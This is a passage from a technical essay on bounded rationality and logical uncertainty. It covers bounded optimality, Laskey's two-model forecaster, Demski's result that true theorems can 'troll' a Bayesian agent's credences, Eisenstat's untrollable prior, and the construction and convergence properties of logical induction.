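In the example with the signals, the agent knows how reliable they are and what they cost to read. An agent choosing an algorithm usually has no such knowledge. It can still apply the rule using its own probabilities, but the rule does not determine how likely it should think it is that an algorithm will finish in time. Under the rule, an agent with an unfounded credence of 2/3 that the algorithm will finish in time should run it, even if it will in fact take a century. The rule also ignores the cost of comparing the algorithms. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the same framework to games, acknowledges that calculating the probabilities might itself be costly and that it assumes agents understand the costs of each machine. It adds that if some agents have no probabilities for lack of computation, we need to think about what an optimal decision would be for them.

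One can also limit an agent's capacity to think instead of assigning a cost to thinking. Halpern and colleagues model such an agent as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it receives signals. They describe a simple family of automata that make repeated decisions in a changing world, as an investor does. The average payoff comes as close to the optimum as one likes if the automaton has enough internal states and the world changes rarely enough. The automata also reproduce people's behaviour in a series of experimental tasks. This approach avoids the regress because the theorist chooses and evaluates the automaton, which does not itself decide how to think.

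### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian turn this into a general standard. They evaluate programs instead of individual choices or deliberations. Fix a machine M, a class of environments with a probability p(E) for each environment E, and a utility function U on the histories that can result. The value of a program is

V(program) = Σ p(E) × U(history that results when M runs the program in E), summed over all E.

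An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine M can run has a higher value. The utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent does not have to represent that function.

Time matters in this definition because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that finds the perfect move but takes 10^50 times too long loses on the clock and gets a low score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify one.

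Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that reads addresses and sorts mail. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. Suppose instead that the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine runs all three procedures in order of speed. It has only the first result between seconds 2 and 7 and has the second from then on, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slowest procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the letter usually arrives before it finishes. For harder problems, they define a weaker, asymptotic standard and construct programs that meet it under any time constraints.

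Bounded optimality also supports the intuition about the bet on π if the class of environments contains many such bets. Suppose the environment offers the agent a bet on a randomly chosen remote digit, that about half of these digits are 1, and that no program the machine can run predicts them better than chance. A program that always bets gets about 0.5 on average, so the best program takes the guaranteed 0.6. But if the class contains only the bet on the 10^100th digit, the best program makes the right choice without calculating anything. The standard therefore depends on the class chosen, as MacFie's average scores do.

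The designer also has to know what the programs will do. In the mail-sorting example, the running times and the quality of the results are given. For the chess computer, the designer would have to compare 2^(2^26) possible contents of its memory, by running them or proving something about how they would behave. That takes far more computation than the chess computer has. In his own theory, MacFie explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the person who evaluates the methods can carry out any analysis required. He says that this is false but worth assuming, because uncertainty at that level would create another regress.

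Bounded optimality is thus a standard applied to the agent from outside. The agent just runs its program, and the standard is well defined even if nobody knows which program meets it. But designers are limited too. When they choose a program without knowing how well each would do, they face the same kind of decision as the agent with the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues deny that any theory could specify how best to use a fixed amount of computation on every problem.

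### A forecaster with two models at a time

Some procedures are simple enough for a limited agent to carry out. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, considers an agent that forecasts a sequence of events and learns after each forecast whether the event occurred. It has a finite set of models, each of which is a recipe for calculating forecasts. Ideally, it would average the forecasts of all the models, weighted by their probabilities given the data so far. That is too much computation, so it works with two models at a time:

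1. Make a forecast with the current model, and pick another model at random for comparison.
2. For each of the two models, multiply its prior probability by the probability that it gave to everything observed so far.
3. Keep the model with the higher result and repeat.

Suppose the probability of rain each day is 0.8 under model A and 0.5 under model B, and the two models have equal prior probabilities. After ten days, eight of them wet, the probability of the data is 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067, under A and 0.5^10, or about 0.0010, under B. The agent keeps A without having to calculate the total over all the models, which the ideal average would require. Laskey proves that if every model comes up for comparison infinitely often, the agent's forecasts converge to those of the ideal average: a difference of any fixed size becomes less and less probable. The proof assumes that the agent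 is right to trust that average.

The procedure requires a perfect memory, because the agent has to test each new model on all the past data. Laskey therefore also considers a forgetful agent that compares two models only on the data from a short trial period. This agent does not converge to the ideal forecasts, because it can always drop a good model after an unlucky trial. If A is correct and the trial lasts two days, the agent prefers B unless both days are wet, so it chooses the wrong model 36% of the time. With a ten-day trial this falls to about 12%, but the agent then takes longer to drop a bad model.

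Unlike bounded optimality, Laskey's procedure specifies what the agent should forecast today. But Laskey does not claim that the procedure is optimal. The convergence result would hold even if the first million forecasts were terrible, and, as Laskey writes, "Real forecasters cannot wait until infinity". Early forecasts depend on which model the agent starts with and how it picks the alternatives, and Laskey requires only that each model keeps coming up for consideration.

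## Updating on proofs one at a time

Laskey's forecaster learns by observing events, but an agent can learn a remote digit of π only by calculation or proof. If the agent were coherent relative to PA, it would learn nothing from a proof. A natural compromise is to start from a computable prior that is coherent only relative to a weaker logic, so that many theorems have a probability below 1, and to condition on each theorem when someone proves it.

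Updating on proofs one at a time keeps Bayes' rule, treats proofs as evidence, and gives the agent a definite credence at every moment. But the agent can end up with almost any belief, depending on the order in which it sees the proofs.

### A prior coherent in propositional logic

Propositional logic is a convenient weaker logic because a program can always check whether finitely many sentences contradict each other propositionally. The check treats any sentence not built with "and", "or", "not" or "if" as a single unit. Demski's 2012 random process draws sentences and keeps those consistent with the ones already kept. It becomes computable if it uses this check instead of looking for contradictions with PA.

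An agent with this prior is initially unsure even of "2 + 2 = 4". When it learns a theorem, it rules out every world where the theorem is false, and it becomes certain of whatever follows by propositional logic from everything it has learned. It still has to be omniscient about propositional logic, but not about arithmetic.

### How true theorems can mislead

Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in some sentence x and 1/2 in an unrelated sentence t. It then learns that x implies t:

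| x | t | Before | After learning x→t |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.45 | 0.818 |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| false | false | 0.05 | 0.091 |

Its credence in x falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, because it has ruled out one of the ways x could be true and none of the ways x could be false. This is often reasonable. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and learning this may reduce someone's confidence in the axiom.

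But suppose that t is itself a theorem that the agent hasn't proved yet. Then x→t is true whether or not x is, and an agent who knew t would learn nothing from it. The agent in the table doesn't know t, so its credence in x falls anyway. Demski shows that one can always find such a theorem. He credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant. It applies to any prior P that is computable, coherent in propositional logic, and gives no theorem of PA probability 0. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1:

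1. There is a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most about 1/2. If there were not, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could calculate these probabilities, but no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences in this way.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is x→t. One can therefore show the agent a correct proof of x→t.
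3. "x and (x→t)" is equivalent in propositional logic to "x and t", so its probability is P(x) × P(t | x), which is at most about half of P(x).
4. "not-x and (x→t)" is equivalent to not-x, so its probability is P(not-x).
5. Conditioning on x→t therefore at least halves the odds of x, which are P(x) divided by P(not-x).

(The "about" in step 1 allows for a program that calculates probabilities only to within some margin. The bound is then 1/2 plus that margin, which can be as small as one likes.)

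The updated credences meet the same conditions as the prior, so one can find another theorem of this kind and update again. If P(x) = 0.9, the odds of x are 9 to 1. Updating on four such theorems reduces the odds to at most 9/16, or a credence of at most 0.36. Updating on ten reduces them to at most 9/1024, or a credence below 0.009.

The same trick can lower the agent's credence in not-x. Updating on a theorem of the form not-x→t, with P(t | not-x) at most 1/2, at least doubles the odds of x. If the credence in x is now 9/1024, ten such theorems bring it back to 0.9 or more, and another four bring it above 0.99. Someone who chooses the proofs, whom Demski calls a troll, can move the agent's credence up and down as often as they like while telling it only truths.

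If x is provable or refutable, the swings end when the agent sees the proof or refutation. Until then, the agent may have to act on a credence that is badly wrong. Suppose the agent with the digit of π has credence 1/2 that the digit is 1 and therefore prefers the guaranteed 0.6 to the bet. A single theorem of the right kind raises this credence to at least 2/3. The bet is then worth at least 2/3 to the agent, so it switches to the bet, although it has learned nothing useful about the digit.

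The damage from a particular theorem can be temporary. If the agent in the table later learns t itself, its credence in x returns to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. However, there are always more theorems the agent doesn't yet expect, so the troll can't run out of them.

### Updating on provability

In Demski's own version, the agent conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t. He had introduced this idea in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* for agents that plan ahead. Such an agent might learn that PA proves t from its own theorem prover or from another computer running the same program, and Demski thought it should treat the two sources alike.

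He also wanted the agent to approve in advance of how it would later respond to proofs. He argued that an agent would want to modify itself if it changed its mathematical beliefs in some way other than conditioning.

For the idea to work, an agent that learns that PA proves t has to become certain of t. PA cannot provide this link in general. Martin Löb showed that PA proves "if PA proves t, then t" only when it already proves t. Demski therefore uses GLS, a logic of provability in which this principle holds for every sentence. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so he can build a computable prior by the same random process as before, using consistency in GLS to decide which sentences to keep. If the agent then learns that PA proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, its credences in them add up to 1, as they should.

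GLS still leaves the agent ignorant of much elementary logic. It treats any sentence about all numbers as a single unit, so the agent need not notice that "every x is equal to itself" and "every y is equal to itself" are equivalent.

The agent can still be trolled, though under slightly narrower conditions. The trick now works on the claim "PA does not refute x". If the agent is unsure of this claim, there is a theorem t such that learning "PA proves t" at least halves the claim's odds. In GLS, anything that PA refutes is false, so the agent's credence in x can't exceed its credence that PA does not refute x. Repeating the trick therefore pushes the agent's credence in x arbitrarily close to 0. Applying the trick to not-x instead pushes the credence in x towards 1, which requires the agent to be unsure whether PA proves x.

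Demski proves that the agent stays unsure forever about some sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. One can therefore insert extra theorems into any sequence of proofs so that the agent's credences in these sentences come arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1, again and again.

In June 2016 Demski questioned his choice of provability logic, partly because he doubted the step from seeing a proof of t to concluding that PA proves t. An agent can imagine a future in which it seems to have a proof of t although PA doesn't prove t, so conditioning on provability is not quite the same as planning for the discovery of a proof.

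His other doubt concerned the requirement that the agent approve of its later beliefs. He had assumed that the agent could approve of them only if it knew in advance how each proof would change them. But it is enough for the agent to have credence p in a claim on the supposition that its later self will have credence p in it. We trust a calculator in this way without being able to predict its answer. If an agent can trust its later self like this, it need not get its later beliefs by conditioning on proofs. This removes much of the motivation for the provability version, which he conceded lacked nearly every other property people wanted from logical updates.

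### Misleading oneself

An agent can be misled in this way without any adversary, because an unlucky run of theorems of the form x→t from its own theorem prover has the same effect as a troll. Demski was less concerned about whether such mathematicians are trollable than about "whether they are trolling themselves".

He initially hoped that a troll would need more computing power than its target. An agent could then protect itself by spending more on its credences than on its theorem prover. In May 2016 he showed that this doesn't work, because a troll does not have to search for especially surprising theorems. It can list all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on in any order it likes, and show the agent x→t₁, x→t₂, x→t₃ and so on. In the simple version without provability, the odds of x after n of these are

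original odds of x × P(t₁ and t₂ and ... and tₙ | x).

The factor on the right falls to 0 as n grows. If it stayed above some positive number, the prior would give positive probability to all the theorems being true together. A randomized program could then use the prior to produce a complete consistent extension of PA with positive probability, which is impossible.

So a single unremarkable list of theorems defeats every agent of this kind, even one that has far more computing power than the troll and predicts exactly which theorem comes next. An agent escapes if it has already proved each t by the time it sees x→t, because it then learns nothing from x→t, but its beliefs will depend on the order of its own proofs.

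A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asks what would happen if the theorem prover always followed x→t with not-x→t. Together the two are equivalent to t, and in the table they would return the credence in x to 0.9. In general, though, they move it to P(x | t), which can differ from P(x), and the differences can accumulate. In 2016 Demski did not know of any order of proofs that would guarantee convergence.

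Somebody in a discussion of the result objected that the agent ignores where its information comes from. When a friend shows you ten red balls from a ball pit, you should conclude less about the rest if she was looking for red ones than if she picked at random. Likewise, an agent that expects a troll to show it evidence against x should discount that evidence. At the time, Demski did not see a good way to model this.

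### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way of modelling the source of the proofs. The agent treats the theorems it sees as statements by an imagined speaker who runs the random process with the propositional check. The speaker repeatedly draws a sentence from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and asserts it if it is propositionally consistent with everything asserted so far.

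The agent now also takes account of the order in which the speaker asserts sentences. If the fifth theorem it sees is t, it conditions on t being the fifth sentence the speaker asserts, not just on t being true. Its credence in x is then the chance that the speaker, continuing from those five assertions, will eventually assert x.

This prevents trolling because the speaker might still assert x next. As long as the assertions so far do not settle x, the agent's credence in x is at least μ(x), the chance of drawing x. It is also at most 1 − μ(not-x), since the speaker might assert not-x next. If x and not-x each have a 0.01 chance of being drawn, no sequence of theorems can move the credence below 0.01 or above 0.99 without settling x.

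A simplified case shows the difference from ordinary conditioning. Suppose the speaker has asserted x→t₁ through x→t₁₀, and from now on draws only x, not-x, the ten t's and their negations. The chances are 0.1 for x, 0.1 for not-x and 0.04 for each of the other twenty. The speaker settles x by asserting x, not-x or the negation of any t, since each of those negations implies not-x. The ten negations have a total chance of 0.4, so the probability that x comes up before not-x and all ten negations is at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1/6. It is somewhat higher because the speaker may assert some of the t's first, which excludes their negations. If the agent had instead started with independent credences of 1/2 in x and in each t and conditioned on the ten implications, its credence in x would have been 1/1025.

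The bounds hold even if a troll, rather than such a speaker, picks every theorem, because they depend only on what the agent assumes about the next draw.

The probabilities of Eisenstat's agent also converge, even for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Let x be such a sentence. Since the chances under μ add up to 1, some finite collection of sentences includes x and is large enough that the total chance of everything outside it is tiny compared with μ(x). If μ(x) is 0.01 and the sentences outside the collection have a total chance of 0.0001, the speaker draws one of them before x less than 1% of the time.

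The sentences in the collection have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some finite time the theorems have ruled out every combination they ever will. A later theorem can affect the credence in x only through sentences outside the collection. These matter less than 1% of the time, so the credence stays almost fixed. A larger collection reduces this 1% margin, so the credence converges.

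The limit depends only on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent relative to PA. No program can compute that limit, but a program can compute the agent's credences at each finite stage to any desired precision. These credences are coherent only relative to propositional logic.

Logical inductors, whose credences are market prices, also converge, but not by conditioning a fixed prior on theorems. Eisenstat showed that an agent's credences can converge while it updates by Bayes' rule.

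### What the prior gives up

The bounds prevent wide swings in credence for only a few sentences. The chances add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any fixed margin. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a chance of at least 0.01, so x and not-x can both have a chance that high for at most 50 pairs. For every other pair, the bounds allow the credence in x to go below 0.01 or above 0.99 before the question is settled.

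This is awkward because arithmetic contains infinitely many sentences that seem to call for the same treatment. If each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on might have some property, then the claims that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on differ only in the number. Only finitely many of these claims can be protected to any given degree, and the choice of which ones seems arbitrary.

The lower bound on credence gives almost no protection to the claim about the 10^100th digit of π. If the claim takes 100 binary symbols to write down, and the chance of a sentence is about 2^(−length), the bound is roughly 10^(−30). The convergence result applies to every sentence, so the swings cannot go on forever. But it puts no useful limit on their size or duration, and an agent that faces the bet today has to act on its present credence. That credence depends on μ, and the theory gives little guidance on which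 μ to use. If μ makes the speaker nine times as likely to assert that the digit is 1 as that it is 0, the agent starts with a credence near 9/10.

The agent's beliefs about mathematics are also false. It believes that the speaker will eventually assert either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ, although a theorem prover for PA will never settle some of them. It also believes that every new theorem is a fresh draw from μ, subject only to propositional consistency. Even after a million theorems of the form x→t, it still expects the next one to be drawn from μ. The agent avoids being misled by a biased source because it never learns that the source is biased.

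This excludes some reasoning that mathematicians value. Many computer scientists doubt that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the claim "P = NP"), partly because so many of the ways it could have been true have failed. That reasoning treats the claim as having a fixed truth value that its consequences can reveal, whereas Eisenstat's agent treats it as something the speaker might still assert on the next draw. The agent's credence in the claim can fall as the implications accumulate, but only because they give the speaker more ways to rule it out. The independence from order seems to depend on this rather unnatural picture.

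### Attempts to let the agent learn more

An extension from February 2018 tries to let the agent learn rules about which sentences the speaker will assert. Along with sentences, the process draws small programs that read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a fixed time. It keeps only the programs that accept everything asserted so far. If some of the remaining programs accept only φ as the next sentence and others accept only not-φ, the process picks one side at random, in proportion to the programs' weights, and discards the other.

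Propositional consistency is one rule of this kind. Another is to reject any list that includes both "machine M outputs φ" and not-φ. An agent that comes to believe this rule trusts M's outputs, including ones it could not check itself. Unlike in Eisenstat's version, the agent could also be unsure about long propositional formulas.

The proposal gave only informal arguments for most of these properties. Its author soon found one of the arguments less clear than it had seemed. A rule can end up rejecting both φ and not-φ, so the process has to discard it, and the agent would then expect even a correct rule to fail at some point.

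*On Learning to Prove* (2019) uses a different representation of mathematical beliefs, which allows Bayesian updating without giving logically equivalent sentences the same probability, so the agent does not have to recognise every equivalence. The memory this representation needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nested "every" and "some" phrases in a sentence, so the paper describes its ideas as theoretical. Simplifying the representation would save memory, but the agent could no longer prove everything that is provable.

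In March 2020 Demski proved a limit on how far one could enrich a prior like Eisenstat's. Suppose an agent's credences are computable, its credences in φ and not-φ always add up to 1, and it also meets these two conditions:

- It gives a positive prior probability to every efficiently computable pattern of assertions, so it can learn any such pattern that the speaker follows.
- It is certain that the speaker is honest, so its credence in φ is never lower than its credence that the speaker will at some point assert φ.

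Suppose the speaker follows a simple program that lists exactly the theorems of PA. As the agent hears more of the list, its credence that the speaker is following this program eventually rises above 1/2. From then on, for every theorem t, it must have credence above 1/2 that the speaker will at some point assert t, and so credence above 1/2 in t itself. It must also have credence below 1/2 in every refutable sentence. No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way, so no agent can meet all the conditions.

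Eisenstat's agent avoids the contradiction because it assumes from the start that the speaker draws from μ, and so never learns that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA. A computable agent that could learn this would have to allow that an apparently honest speaker might say something false, or else have credences in φ and not-φ that don't add up to 1.

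## Logical induction: beliefs judged by how they improve

Eisenstat's agent updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule, and its credences converge because of what it assumes about the source of its proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops both the fixed prior and Bayes' rule. It treats credences as prices and lets them change in any way from one day to the next, as long as no efficient trader can exploit the whole series.

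"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day, with a credence for every sentence. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count if the sum contains fourteen ones. Writing the credences down separates what the reasoner believes today from what she could work out with more time.

### Prices, proofs and traders

The framework has three parts:

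1. A deductive process is a program that produces a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n and never withdraws one. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. A market is a program that gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the day's price. The price is the reasoner's credence in φ.
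3. A trader is a program that produces a trading rule for each day. The rule determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The choice of time limit is not essential. A stricter limit would allow markets that are cheaper to compute but miss more patterns.

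The trading rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price cannot make the number of shares traded jump. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. If a trader could buy it at every price below 0.50 and sell it at every other price, no price would stop the trading. With a continuous rule, a trader who switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

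A share's worth is unclear until a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's cash and shares in every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It need not be consistent with PA, because a contradiction may take longer than n days to find.

Let V_n(W) be the value in world W of everything the trader holds after day n, minus what it has spent. The trader exploits the market if the set

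{V_n(W) : n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and W is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor relative to the given deductive process.

Suppose a market prices both A and not-A at $0.40 every day. Each day, a trader can buy one share of each for $0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.20. After n days it has gained $0.20 × n. It never risks a loss and its gains have no limit, so these prices cannot persist in a logical inductor. The trader's profit doesn't depend on whether A is true, or on whether PA can prove or refute A.

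The criterion is much more lenient about ignorance. Suppose the market prices "the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1" at 0.50, and the digit is in fact 1. A trader whose program happens to contain this fact could buy a share every day. Until the deductive process settles the digit, there is a plausible world in which it is 0 and the shares are worthless, so the trader's worst-case value falls by 0.50 a day. The proof arrives after a vast but finite number of days. If the price stayed at 0.50 after that, the trader would gain 0.50 a day forever, so the price must eventually rise to 1. But the gains on shares bought before the proof are finite, and finite gains do not count as exploitation, whereas the ordinary Dutch book argument rules out a credence of 1/2 in the digit being 1 from the first day.

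### Computing the prices

It is not obvious that such a market exists, since it has to withstand infinitely many traders, including some that nobody has thought of. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is one for every deductive process by constructing it:

1. List the traders. No program can always tell whether another program is efficient, so the list contains every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid trading rule when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
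2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. This version scales down any trade that would risk more than it has left. If the original trader never loses as much as b dollars, the capped version trades exactly as it does.
3. Combine them. Give the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), let it start on day k, and add up all the weighted trades. The total is a single trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm.
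4. Each day, set prices at which the firm can make almost no profit.

The weights limit the firm's total losses to 2 dollars, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If some efficient trader exploits the market, so does one of its capped versions. That version's weighted gains grow without limit, while the rest of the firm can lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm exploits the market too. Suppose the trader that gains 0.20 dollars a day from A and not-A is third on the list. Its version with a 1-dollar budget has a weight of 1/16, so it adds 0.0125 dollars a day to the firm's value. After 160 days of trading, it has added 2 dollars, enough to cover the most the rest of the firm could lose. Therefore, if the firm can't exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

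Step 4 looks circular, because the prices depend on the firm's trades and the trades depend on the prices. The solution uses a rule for adjusting a trial list of prices. For each sentence, the rule takes the trial price and adds the number of shares the firm would buy at the trial prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then lowers any result above 1 to 1 and raises any result below 0 to 0.

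Since the firm's trades are continuous, so is this rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm can only buy shares in a sentence for a dollar each or sell them for nothing. A share is never worth more than a dollar or less than nothing, so the firm cannot profit in any world.

Suppose the firm's rule is to buy 1 − P(A) − P(not-A) shares of both A and not-A, where a negative number means selling. If both trial prices are 0.40, the firm buys 0.20 shares of each, and the adjustment raises both prices to 0.60. The firm then sells 0.20 shares of each, and the adjustment lowers both prices back to 0.40. With repeated adjustments, the prices would alternate between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, even though every pair of prices that adds up to 1 is a fixed point.

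The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the firm gains no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to less than 1 dollar over all days, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The search always ends, but it can take an extremely long time. If the firm trades k sentences, checking one list of prices can mean going through 2^k combinations of truth values. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^200 lists to try and about 10^30 combinations to check for each. The market does far more computation than the traders it is designed to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm is impractical and intended as a theoretical result.

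### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Proofs that a logical inductor has some property usually describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking it. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.20 each time while never holding more than one share. A logical inductor cannot be exploited in this way, so the price of every sentence must converge to a limit, P_∞(φ). Choosing the order of the proofs therefore cannot make these credences swing forever, although it can do so for an agent that conditions an ordinary prior on each theorem.

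The limits are also coherent relative to PA. If a theorem's price stayed at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 0.05 each time. If the limits for two incompatible sentences did not add up to the limit for their disjunction, a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other. No program can compute a coherent function, so these limits are not computable, but the daily prices approximate them.

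A sentence that PA leaves open has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose its price tended to 0. A trader with 1 dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would collect ever more shares without spending more than its dollar. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's possible gains would be unbounded. The same argument, applied to the sentence's negation, shows that the price can't tend to 1. The limit must stay further from 0 and 1 when a shorter program can print the sentence.

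As with Demski's 2012 prior, the limit for "PA is consistent" is therefore below 1, which violates the Gaifman condition. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n increases.

Logical induction's more distinctive results are about credences before proofs are found. The approximations to Demski's prior already converged to something coherent, and it is even easy to get the theorems right in the limit, by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof is found.

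### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, …, then P_n(φ_n), a logical inductor's credence in φ_n on day n, tends to 1, however long the theorems' proofs are. In their example, a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once, but it can prove each case by running the program on that input. For large enough n, the inductor's credence that the output on input n will be 0, 1 or 2 is close to 1 by day n, even if the run takes until day 2^n.

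The trader behind this result buys a share of φ_n when its price on day n is below 0.95. It then waits for φ_n to be proved, however long that takes, before looking for another underpriced theorem. It never has more than one share awaiting proof, so it risks less than a dollar. If underpriced theorems kept appearing, it would gain at least 0.05 infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

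Prices come to reflect logical relations in the same way. Suppose that for each n there are seven claims about long computations, and exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. The sum of the nth group's prices on day n then approaches 3 as n grows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when one program has to judge whether another will cooperate with it. The first program can read the other's source code, but may have to act before it can prove what the other will do.

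The theorem closest to the bet on π concerns sentences that look random. Consider the claims "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits soon become too remote to compute in time. Each claim is either provable or refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true claims tends to p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can select, even a method that uses the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n) then tends to p.

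Assuming, as before, that nobody can predict such digits efficiently, p would be 1/10 for these digits and 1/2 for the corresponding claims about binary digits. If the market priced the claims about 7s at 0.20 infinitely often, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out a dollar on only about one in ten, for an average gain of 0.10 per share. The proof has to spread these trades out so that an unlucky run does not ruin the trader.

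A related theorem on calibration shows that about 80% of the claims a logical inductor prices near 0.80 are true in the long run, provided that the proportion of true ones converges. It may not. Suppose one sentence depends on a single remote digit, the next ten all depend on another, the next hundred on a third, and so on, with every sentence in a group true if its digit is even. The sensible price for each sentence is 0.50. But after a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the claims priced at 0.50 so far have been true, and a later, larger group of false sentences can reverse this.

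### Beliefs about later beliefs

A logical inductor also handles sentences that refer to their own prices. For each day n, take a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". Its price on day n tends to 0.50 as n grows. The sentence is true if that price is slightly below 0.50 and false if it is slightly above, but the difference is too small for an efficient trader to exploit.

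The prices also come to agree with the reasoner's expectations about its own later prices. For any efficiently written sequence of claims, the price of the nth claim on day n gets ever closer to the price the reasoner then expects it to have on a later day, such as day 2n. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep expecting that tomorrow's thinking will raise its credence in such claims without raising it today. This theorem gives a long-run version of the trust in later beliefs that Demski described in 2016, and it does not require the agent to condition on proofs.

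Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the logical induction criterion to secure two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and then derived ten more from it. They claim only that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, and the fact that so many properties follow from one condition is good evidence for that. Their algorithm is not efficient, and it does not learn universal claims from their instances in Gaifman's sense. It also does not direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision, so it does not answer Savage's complaint about the effort that thinking takes. They regard it as unclear whether the algorithm can handle questions about what would follow if a theorem were false, or the problem of old evidence.

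### Why today's credence remains open

These theorems concern limits or infinite sequences of claims. On any particular day the prices can be incoherent, and in the algorithm above they always are. The algorithm gives a positive price only to the finitely many sentences that the firm trades that day. Every other sentence has a price of 0, and its negation may too. If no trader active on the first day mentions the 10^100th digit of π, the algorithm gives credence 0 both to the digit being 1 and to its being 0.

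Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, in which a market on day 17 might price ψ at 0.01 but "φ and ψ" at 0.12, because its prices do not yet reflect how the two are related. Dividing the second price by the first gives φ a credence of 1,200% conditional on ψ, so they cap conditional credences at 100%.

The next day's prices also need not come from conditioning today's prices on the new theorems. Conditioning can never raise a credence from 0, but the algorithm often does. There is a theorem about conditional prices, but it relates one whole series of prices to another and does not derive tomorrow's prices from today's. If we divide P_n(φ and ψ) by P_n(ψ) on every day n, capping the ratio at 1, the resulting series is a logical inductor for PA with ψ added as an axiom. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their updating mechanism "is not very transparent"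 and that a more principled account of the individual steps may be possible.

Another theorem shows that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is, so the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that remains one after every price on the 23rd day is set to 0. Roughly, this is because a trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on finitely many days, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. If a trader's later trades depend on the altered prices, the original prices can be written into its program so that those trades stay the same.

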